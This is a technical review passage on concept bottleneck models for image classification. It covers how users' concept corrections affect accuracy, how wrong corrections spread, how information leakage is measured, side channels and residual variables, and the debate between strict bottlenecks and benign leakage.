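Checking uncertain concepts first may not help if the user is uncertain about them too. For example, the model may be unsure about a belly because it is out of view, and then the user can't see it either. Collins and colleagues therefore suggest considering whether the concepts that are hard for the model are also hard for people. The best concept to ask about is one that the model is uncertain about, the person can see and the label depends on. Ordering concepts by uncertainty uses only the first of these criteria.

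### When the answers are sometimes wrong

Skirzyński and colleagues compared three sources of corrections for their robots: the true labels, a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time, and a language model that looks at the image. They corrected a robot only if this was reasonably likely to change its label. The table shows label accuracy with the seven concepts from the true rule:

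| Model | No corrections | Up to one, true labels | Up to one, expert | All, true labels | All, expert | All, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 91.8% | 88.6% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 87.8% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 85.0% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 85.4% | 84.7% |

When the corrections came from true labels, one correction gave the standard CBM nearly all of the possible gain. When they came from the expert, one correction helped, but correcting all the concepts undid more than half of that gain. The expert's additional answers replaced many predictions that were already right. People relying on an intervention curve drawn with true labels would therefore be likely to keep correcting concepts after they should have stopped.

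The language model also answered about 80% of the questions correctly, but with its corrections the CBM achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% with the expert's. The language model could only guess whether a robot had knees, and this was the concept that needed correcting most often. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sources' answers about knees, the gains switched too. A corrector's average accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on the concepts the CBM gets wrong.

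The ECBM became less accurate after a single perfect correction. In this benchmark, it stops predicting the label directly from the image once someone corrects a concept, so part of the drop probably comes from losing that direct path. The robots' body parts vary almost independently, so knowing that a robot has a square head doesn't help predict its ears. The results are therefore weak evidence about the value of propagation.

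When CLIP or a language model had supplied the concepts, correcting them with true labels usually made the models worse. With concepts labelled by CLIP, correcting all of them reduced the CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues traced this to leakage by rounding the models' own concept predictions to 0 or 1. This left every yes-or-no answer the same, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. A hard bottleneck such as the SCBM's should be less vulnerable to this problem.

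Their Sudoku benchmark measures human work more directly. When the model leaves a board to a person, the person can verify individual rows, columns and blocks:

work saved = share of boards the model decides − average share of concepts a person verifies

Suppose a model decides 70% of the boards alone, and a person verifies 3 of the 27 concepts on each remaining board. This verification takes 0.3 × 3/27, or 3.3%, of the work of verifying every concept on every board. If the model can then decide another 10% of the boards, the total saving is 70% + 10% − 3.3%, or 76.7% of that work.

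| Model | Work saved without help | With up to 3 concepts verified | With all 27 verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% |
| CEM | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| ECBM | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% |

These figures are for the clearer images. The ECBM gained the most from a few verified concepts but still saved the least work. For the CBM and the ECBM, verifying every concept was worse than verifying three, because many boards remained undecided even when the model had all the correct concepts.

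### What people do with the controls

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested CBMs with 705 people in two studies, each with a different group. One was on recognising fraudulent emails and the other on telling two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's label, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change these concepts and see the label update. The model was a standard CBM without propagation.

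| Help | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Being able to change the concepts made little difference overall. About a third of the people with this option never used it. Among those who used it, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone, but these people may have been more motivated. For the emails, excluding the people who never changed a concept did not change the result.

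The participants made far fewer changes than a typical simulation does, averaging 0.7 per email and one per sparrow, out of six concepts. If people behave similarly with larger models, the first one or two corrections matter most, which favours the SCBM over the autoregressive CBM. The rest of the curve, up to all 112 concepts, would then have little practical importance.

Many of the changes were also wrong according to the dataset. For the sparrows, people changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. For the emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. If a model got 85% of its concepts right, these rates would produce about five repairs and four new errors per 100 sparrow concepts, and about three repairs and eight new errors per 100 email concepts.

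Some of these may not be errors in the usual sense, because people can disagree about email concepts such as "time pressure", and they may have changed a concept just to see what would happen. A model that propagates corrections would need to distinguish such an experiment from a judgment about the email, because only the judgment is evidence about the other concepts.

### How a wrong correction spreads

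In a standard CBM, a user's wrong answer makes only one concept wrong, but if the model propagates corrections, related concepts can become wrong too. In the earlier SCBM example, confirming a yellow breast raised the probability of a yellow belly from 0.45 to 0.95. The probability would rise by the same amount if the user had mistaken a brown breast for a yellow one.

A simple calculation shows when the risk is worth taking. Suppose that the user's answer completely determines several related concepts, so that they all become right if the answer is right and wrong if it is wrong. The user is right with probability q, regardless of whether the model was right, and the model had a share w of the related concepts wrong. A right answer repairs the share w, and a wrong one ruins the share 1 − w. The expected gain is

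q × w − (1 − q) × (1 − w) = q + w − 1,

which is positive only if q is greater than 1 − w. In other words, the user has to be more accurate about the concept they check than the model already was about the related ones. On CUB, where models get about 95% of the concepts right, an 80% accurate user would do more harm than good in an average photograph. In a photograph where the model has half of the related concepts wrong, the same user would help a great deal. Real propagation is usually partial, which reduces both the benefit and the damage.

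None of the experiments in this section directly measures whether wrong answers spread to other concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested only correct answers and leave user error to further research. Collins and colleagues tested only CBMs and CEMs, which don't propagate corrections. The closest evidence is the ECBM's results with the 80% accurate expert, but those measure label accuracy rather than errors in the concepts. A direct test would give an SCBM and a hard CBM the same wrong answers and count the errors in the concepts nobody had checked.

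A joint distribution also offers a remedy, since it can treat an answer as evidence that may be mistaken. In the earlier autoregressive example, a yellow breast had a probability of 0.4, and confirming it raised the probability of a yellow belly from 0.48 to 0.9. If the user is right only 80% of the time, the probability of a yellow breast becomes

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73,

and the belly rises only to 0.71. A model that samples lists of concepts could do this by giving a weight of 0.8 to lists that agree with the answer and 0.2 to the others. An energy-based model could add −ln 0.8 or −ln 0.2 to the energy. Both would need a realistic error rate for each concept, since a corrector with an average accuracy of 80% may, like the language model with the robots' knees, only be guessing about the concept that matters.

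## Whether the explanations become more faithful

An explanation is faithful if the label depends on the photograph only through what the named concepts mean. If a model lists "yellow belly" and "yellow crown" but recognises a warbler by the shape of its eye, its explanation is unfaithful, even if both concepts and the species are correct.

Accuracy does not reveal the problem. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two soft CBMs on images of rendered shapes, giving the concept loss ten times less weight in one than in the other. Both models got practically every concept and label right. The researchers then set all the concepts to their true values, which should have changed nothing, since the concepts were already right. The model with the stronger concept loss still got every label right, but the other's label accuracy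 fell to about 33%. Its label predictor had been using the exact values of the concept scores, which the true values replaced.

### Measuring leakage

Measures of leakage use mutual information. I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing b reduces the uncertainty about a. Parisini and colleagues define a concepts-task leakage score for each concept i:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) )

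Here ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ is the true value and H(y) is the entropy of the label. Suppose half of the images show cats and half show dogs, and all of them have fur. The true value of "fur" then contains no information about the label. If the model scores "fur" at 0.97 for every cat and 0.96 for every dog, the score determines the label, and the CTL is 1.

A second metric, interconcept leakage, measures whether the predicted concept scores contain more information about each other than the true concepts do. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far it has spread). The two are correlated, but doctors assess them separately, so a score for grade should not also encode the stage.

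Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts together:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | c, ĉ)

The leakage estimate compares two classifiers, one trained to predict the label from the true concepts and the other from both the true concepts and the predicted scores. The estimate is the difference between their log losses, so losses of 1.2 and 0.9 give a leakage of 0.3. In tests on artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates mostly fell when the leakage did, but a few were negative, which true leakage cannot be.

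This measure does not work on the usual version of CUB, where the true concepts determine the species. H(y | c) is therefore zero, so the measured leakage is zero for every model, including the joint model of Havasi and colleagues that identified 82.1% of the birds but almost never predicted a complete list of concepts correctly. CTL can still detect leakage on CUB because it evaluates each concept separately. A single yes-or-no concept can supply at most 13% of the information needed to identify one of 200 equally common species, so a concept score that supplies more must be leaking.

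Both measures describe what the scores contain, which the label predictor does not always use. Parisini and colleagues compared CTL with the accuracy that models lost to leakage once all their concepts were corrected, and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.84 on six datasets.

### The path each model leaves open

| Model | What the label depends on | How other information can reach the label |
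|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive CBM | Sampled zeros and ones | Only through the choice of zeros and ones |
| SCBM | Sampled zeros and ones | The same, but joint training can exploit it |
| ProbCBM | 16 numbers per concept | Through anything else those numbers encode |
| ECBM | Concepts and image features | Directly, through the class energy |

ProbCBM normally trains its concept predictor first, so the label loss can't train its embeddings to encode the species. But the embeddings still contain whatever information the network needed to recognise the concepts, and the label predictor can use all of it. This may partly explain why ProbCBM identified 71.8% of birds correctly in tests by Galliamov and colleagues, compared with 65.0% for a hard CBM with the same concept accuracy. Some of this gain may be legitimate, since an embedding can also represent uncertainty about a concept.

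The ECBM has the most direct path from image to species, since its class energy identifies the birds just as well without the concepts. The concepts are therefore more like a second prediction made alongside the species than the reason for it. They may still be accurate and useful, but a user can't infer from them why the model predicted a species.

### What sampling zeros and ones removes

Parisini and colleagues treat hard CBMs as free of leakage by construction. This is right for models that train the concept and label predictors separately, but an SCBM trains them jointly, so its concept predictor could in principle learn to pass extra information about the label through the sampled concepts.

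Suppose an SCBM gives "fur" and "tail" probabilities of 0.97 and 0.96 for a cat, and 0.96 and 0.97 for a dog, and samples them independently. For a cat, 3.9% of the samples have fur without a tail and 2.9% have a tail without fur. The label predictor could learn to output "cat" for the first combination, "dog" for the second and "undecided" for the rest. Averaged over many samples, the probability of "cat" would be 0.505 for a cat and 0.495 for a dog. With enough samples, the model would classify every animal correctly, but with 200 it would be right only about 71% of the time.

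Training a hard model is unlikely to produce such a code. A soft model can multiply the difference between the two scores by a large weight and become almost certain of the label. A hard model samples the concept instead, so a probability of 0.505 lowers the label loss by only about 0.01. To lower it much further, the model would have to predict "no tail" for many cats, which would increase the concept loss and make the leakage easier to notice through poor concept accuracy.

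Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) tested this experimentally in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. In one of their datasets, Shapes3D, each image shows an object in a coloured room. The label is the object's shape, and the named concepts carry little information about it. The researchers measured how much the concept representations revealed about the colours of the floor and walls, which were not among the concepts. The last two rows show results for their own model, the minimal CBM, which penalises leakage.

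| Model | Uncertainty about the room's colours removed | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% |
| CBM | 18.1% | 100% |
| ECBM | 47.1% | 100% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 18.4% | 29.7% |
| SCBM | 21.8% | 29.7% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% |

The logits of the SCBM and the autoregressive CBM contained about as much extra information as those of a standard CBM. Almost none of it affected the label predictions, since both models had the accuracy expected from the named concepts alone. The SCBM did no better than the autoregressive model, so joint training does not seem to have produced a useful code for the extra information. This is strong evidence that hard sampling keeps such information from influencing the predicted label, though the probabilities shown to a user may still reflect things other than the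 concept.

In the weak-penalty row, the model's representations contained very little information about the room, yet it got every label right. A small amount of extra information was therefore enough to determine the shape, so a low leakage score does not show that leakage has no effect on the labels.

### A concept list that works as a species code

A hard bottleneck can also be unfaithful in a way that none of these measures would detect. Each species in CUB has its own fixed list of concepts, so a model that predicts a valid list has in effect chosen a species. This is probably why the autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues predicted the complete list and the species correctly about equally often (81.4% and 81.7%).

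The model may also have recognised a yellow warbler first and then output its list of concepts, including "yellow belly" even though the belly is out of view. The label predictor would receive only correct concept values, so there would be no leakage. But the explanation "this is a yellow warbler because its belly is yellow" would be backwards, because the model would have inferred the yellow belly from the species.

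Learning which concepts go together makes it easier for a model to predict a concept without detecting it in the image. In an autoregressive CBM, the first few concepts can narrow down the species, and the later networks can predict the rest from what they learned about that species in training. An SCBM can do the same through its means and covariance.

Inferring a hidden feature from visible ones is reasonable, but the explanation is misleading if it presents the inferred feature as visible in the photograph. To test for this, researchers could cover the belly or change its colour in the photograph and check whether the prediction for "yellow belly" changes while the predictions for the other parts stay the same.

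### When important concepts are missing

Closing every path for leakage makes a model less accurate if the named concepts don't contain enough information to predict the label. Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts from three artificial datasets and trained soft CBMs with three strengths of concept loss. In eight of the nine cases, leakage was higher than with the full set of concepts.

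Havasi and colleagues instead add a side channel, a list z of unnamed zero-or-one variables that the label predictor receives along with the named concepts. They used 20 such variables for the hospital data and 100 for CUB. Training maximises

ln p(c | x) + ln E[ p(y | c, z) ],

where E is the average over values of z sampled from the network's prediction for x. The label predictor always receives the true concepts c during training, so z is useful only for information they lack.

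A user can also switch the channel off. A small extra network then guesses z from the named concepts instead of the photograph. Comparing the two modes gives a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x) ≈ [ H(y) − loss with z guessed from c ] / [ H(y) − loss with z predicted from x ]

For 200 equally common species, H(y) is 5.3. If the label loss is 1.3 with the channel off and 0.5 with it on, C is 4.0/4.8, or about 0.83. A C of 1 means the photograph adds nothing once the true concepts are known.

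When some concepts were removed, the hard model matched the accuracy of a jointly trained soft CBM as long as its side channel was on. With the channel off, it was as accurate as a hard model without one. Havasi and colleagues conclude that the channel contains the information that a soft model would leak. Corrections still worked, although on CUB they helped less when the model had only one or two groups of concepts.

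On CUB, the score reached 1 before all the concept groups had been added, but adding more groups still improved the accuracy of labels predicted from the true concepts. This can happen because the annotations include features that the photograph doesn't show, such as a yellow belly when the belly is out of view. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the concepts determine the label or that the model can predict the concepts.

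*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes a simpler measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score. This is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same when the side channel no longer depends on the input. A score of 60% means that removing this dependence changes 40% of the labels. For that score on a test set of 1,000 images, the paper gives a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality it uses gives about 56% to 64%.

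They also turn the score into a training penalty on the difference between the predictions with and without the channel. Dropout is a remedy that needs less computation. It would switch the whole channel off for a random share of the training images, so the label predictor would have to learn to work from the concepts alone, but it could still depend heavily on the channel whenever it was on. ProbCBM's training does something similar for each concept when it replaces half of the embeddings with anchors.

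A side channel can also make up for a label predictor that is too simple. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present and "no" otherwise. The concepts determine the label, but no linear layer can compute it from them, so a model with a linear layer has to rely on the channel. Parisini and colleagues found the same effect without a side channel. On one dataset with a non-linear rule, a hard CBM with too simple a label predictor reached 85.4%, while a soft one reached 99.8% by leaking. A more flexible label predictor might therefore be enough, which is worth checking before adding unnamed variables.

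### Residual variables that respond to corrections

The unnamed variables of Havasi and colleagues do not change when a user corrects a concept. If the model mistakes a seal for a wolf, correcting "flippers" leaves any unnamed variables that support "wolf" as they were. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, from October 2026, extends the SCBM to solve this problem. Its model, Res-SCBM, draws the logits of the named concepts and of the unnamed residual variables from one normal distribution:

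(η_c, η_r) ~ N( (μ_c, μ_r), Σ ), where Σ has the blocks Σ_cc, Σ_cr, Σ_rc and Σ_rr

The blocks Σ_cr and Σ_rc contain the covariances between concepts and residuals. As in the SCBM, a linear label predictor receives a sampled zero or one for every variable.

When a user corrects a concept, the SCBM's conditioning formula now updates the residuals too. Suppose the logit of "flippers" has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with a residual variable that is active for most sea animals. Raising the "flippers" logit from −1 to 3 raises the residual's mean by 2/4 × 4 = 2. If that mean was −1, it becomes 1, and the residual's probability of being active, evaluated at the mean, rises from 0.27 to 0.73.

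The residuals have to depend on the concepts, but only partly. If a residual were independent of all the concepts, correcting a concept would never change it, and if the concepts fully determined it, it would add no information.

Training uses the SCBM's loss plus a second label loss, computed after setting every concept to its true value and updating the residuals to match. This intervention-aware loss, from *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), penalises a label predictor that ignores the corrected concepts.

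The experiments used the full concept sets of CUB and AwA2 and a reduced version of each. The reduced set for AwA2 has nine concepts: black, grey, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. The table shows label accuracy before any corrections, with 20 residual variables.

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
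| Network without concepts | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear layer on the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| SCBM | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM without the extra loss | 70.9% | 64.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

With nine concepts, the SCBM lost more than 23 percentage points of accuracy, while Res-SCBM lost only one. A linear layer given the true values of all nine concepts reached only 76.2%, so at least 15 points of Res-SCBM's accuracy must come from the residuals. Twenty binary variables have about a million combinations, more than enough to encode all 50 animals.

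Corrections still had a large effect. On CUB with 22 concepts, correcting all of them raised Res-SCBM's accuracy above 90%, close to CEM's. After only a few corrections, Res-SCBM was more accurate than CEM.

The intervention-aware loss is essential when there are many residuals. With 500 residual variables and without this loss, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy. With the loss, corrections worked about as well as with 20 residuals. Concept predictions improved similarly in both cases, so the difference came from whether the label predictor used the corrected concepts.

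Two results on AwA2 are less favourable to Res-SCBM. As with the SCBM, the first corrections slightly lowered the AUC of the concept predictions, though the AUC later recovered. Even with all 85 concepts corrected, Res-SCBM did not reach the 100% accuracy that a linear layer achieves from the true concepts, because the residuals sometimes still led it to a wrong label.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of the main new idea, which is updating the residuals through their covariance with the concepts. Both versions of Res-SCBM have the joint covariance, so comparing them shows the effect of the loss. Setting the covariances between concepts and residuals to zero and keeping everything else the same would show whether updating the residuals helps. The paper also doesn't report how often the residuals change the predicted label, which Debot and Marra's score would measure.

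### The case for restricting each representation

Almudévar and colleagues argue that a standard CBM has no real bottleneck. The concept loss requires the score for "yellow belly" to predict a yellow belly, but it does not prevent the score from encoding other information. If each concept has a vector instead of a single score, that vector could in principle encode the entire photograph and still achieve a perfect concept loss. Changing the vector would then change more than the information about the belly, and a user could not know what else had changed.

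Their minimal CBM adds a penalty that makes each representation predictable from its own concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is

½ (m − t)²,

where m is the mean of the representation for this photograph, and the target t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. All photographs with a yellow belly are therefore pulled towards the same value, which removes small differences that could encode something else. Adding random noise to the representation makes any remaining differences harder to use.

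In the Shapes3D table, a strong penalty can remove the extra information, but accuracy falls when the label depends on it. Almudévar and colleagues regard this drop as a sign that the model no longer relies on unnamed information. With weaker penalties, their model also benefited most from corrections on CUB and CIFAR-10, while corrections sometimes made the standard CBM worse. But on CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty reduced the measured leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, so the method worked much less well on real photographs.

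A perfect bottleneck of this kind would also conflict with the purpose of probabilistic CBMs. The representation of "yellow belly" would need to have the same distribution for every bird with a yellow belly, so it could not show greater uncertainty when the belly is out of view. In practice, the penalty still lets the representation express uncertainty. If a belly is yellow in half of the photographs that look a certain way, the penalty is lowest at m = 0, halfway between the two targets. But when uncertainty varies between photographs, a label predictor can use that variation as information.

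Galliamov and colleagues' information penalty lowered the Oracle Impurity Score, which measures how well each concept's representation predicts the other concepts, for all the models they tested on CUB. The score fell from 4.3 to about 2.5 for ProbCBM, and from 8.7 to about 6.1 for a version of CEM trained with corrections. Parisini and colleagues had found this score unreliable because it varies a lot between repeated measurements and is well above zero even for hard CBMs. In Galliamov and colleagues' results, removing the most predictive half of the concepts raised the score of an independently trained hard CBM from 3.8 to 14.3, although its label predictor still received only zeros and ones.

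The penalty may well improve the models, but the evidence for their explanation, that it does so by removing irrelevant information, is mixed. If that explanation were right, the penalised models should contain less information about the image than standard CBMs. Galliamov and colleagues found that standard CBMs sometimes contained less, and they suggest that standard CBMs discard useful information too.

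### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's June 2026 defence of leakage starts from the observation that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. If the list for identifying reptiles lacks "scales", a model restricted to that list can't be accurate. Parisini and colleagues accept this consequence and advise against using concept-based models for a task if the concepts are insufficient and no others are available. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this advice impractical because it would rule out most real tasks.

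Leakage is benign, on this view, if it meets two conditions. Let R be the part of the representation that stays the same when a user corrects the concepts:

- Sufficiency: R contains the label information that the concepts lack, so I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c).
- Localisation: the information about each concept is in the part that a correction changes.

The intervention-aware loss promotes the first condition. After all the concepts have been corrected, the lowest possible label loss is

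H(y | c, R) = H(y | c) − I(y; R | c).

Training can't change H(y | c), so lowering this loss means increasing the information in R. The proof assumes localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that training will usually produce it, since using the corrected values is simpler than encoding the same concepts again elsewhere.

The main experiment used CUB with 22 concepts and a model with 500 additional unnamed variables. With the extra loss, the model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without leakage. It predicted the concepts about as well as the CBM and gained more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as for two CBMs trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the extra loss, 2.0 were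 the same.

This shows that the leaky model used the named concepts in a similar way, but not that they determined its predictions, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. For example, five active concepts with weights of 2 would add 10 to a species' score, while 200 active unnamed variables with weights of 0.1 would add 20. The 26-point gain in accuracy must have come from something other than the named concepts, so the concepts alone don't explain the prediction for many of those birds.

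Successful corrections don't show that the explanations are faithful either, because the loss that makes corrections work also maximises the label information outside the concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that the vectors in concept embedding models (CEMs) clustered by label at every training setting they tried, even though CEMs respond well to corrections. They argue that poor results after corrections prove leakage, but that good results don't rule it out.

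When someone corrects a concept in ProbCBM, a fixed anchor replaces its embedding, which removes any information leaked through that embedding. Leaked information remains only in the embeddings of uncorrected concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga nevertheless counts ProbCBM among the models whose corrections leave leaked information intact. That description fits CEM, because its vectors differ from photograph to photograph.

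Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges limits to this defence. Leaked information may consist of shortcuts, such as a background that happens to appear with a species, and corrections can stop working when the images change. The reply is that shortcuts affect all neural networks. That is true, but people often choose a CBM because they hope to notice such shortcuts, and they can't see one in an unnamed variable.

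Much of the disagreement is about what users need from the model. Benign leakage is clearly better than a strict bottleneck with missing concepts for a user who wants accurate predictions that respond to corrections, but it isn't good enough for someone who has to justify a diagnosis from the listed concepts.

The two sides agree more on design. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate variable for the missing information so that the named concepts don't have to encode it, which is close to what Havasi and colleagues and Res-SCBM do. A model built this way could show two labels for every image, one predicted with the unnamed variables and one without. If the labels agree, the named concepts are enough to support the prediction, and if they differ, the user knows that the named concepts alone don't explain it.
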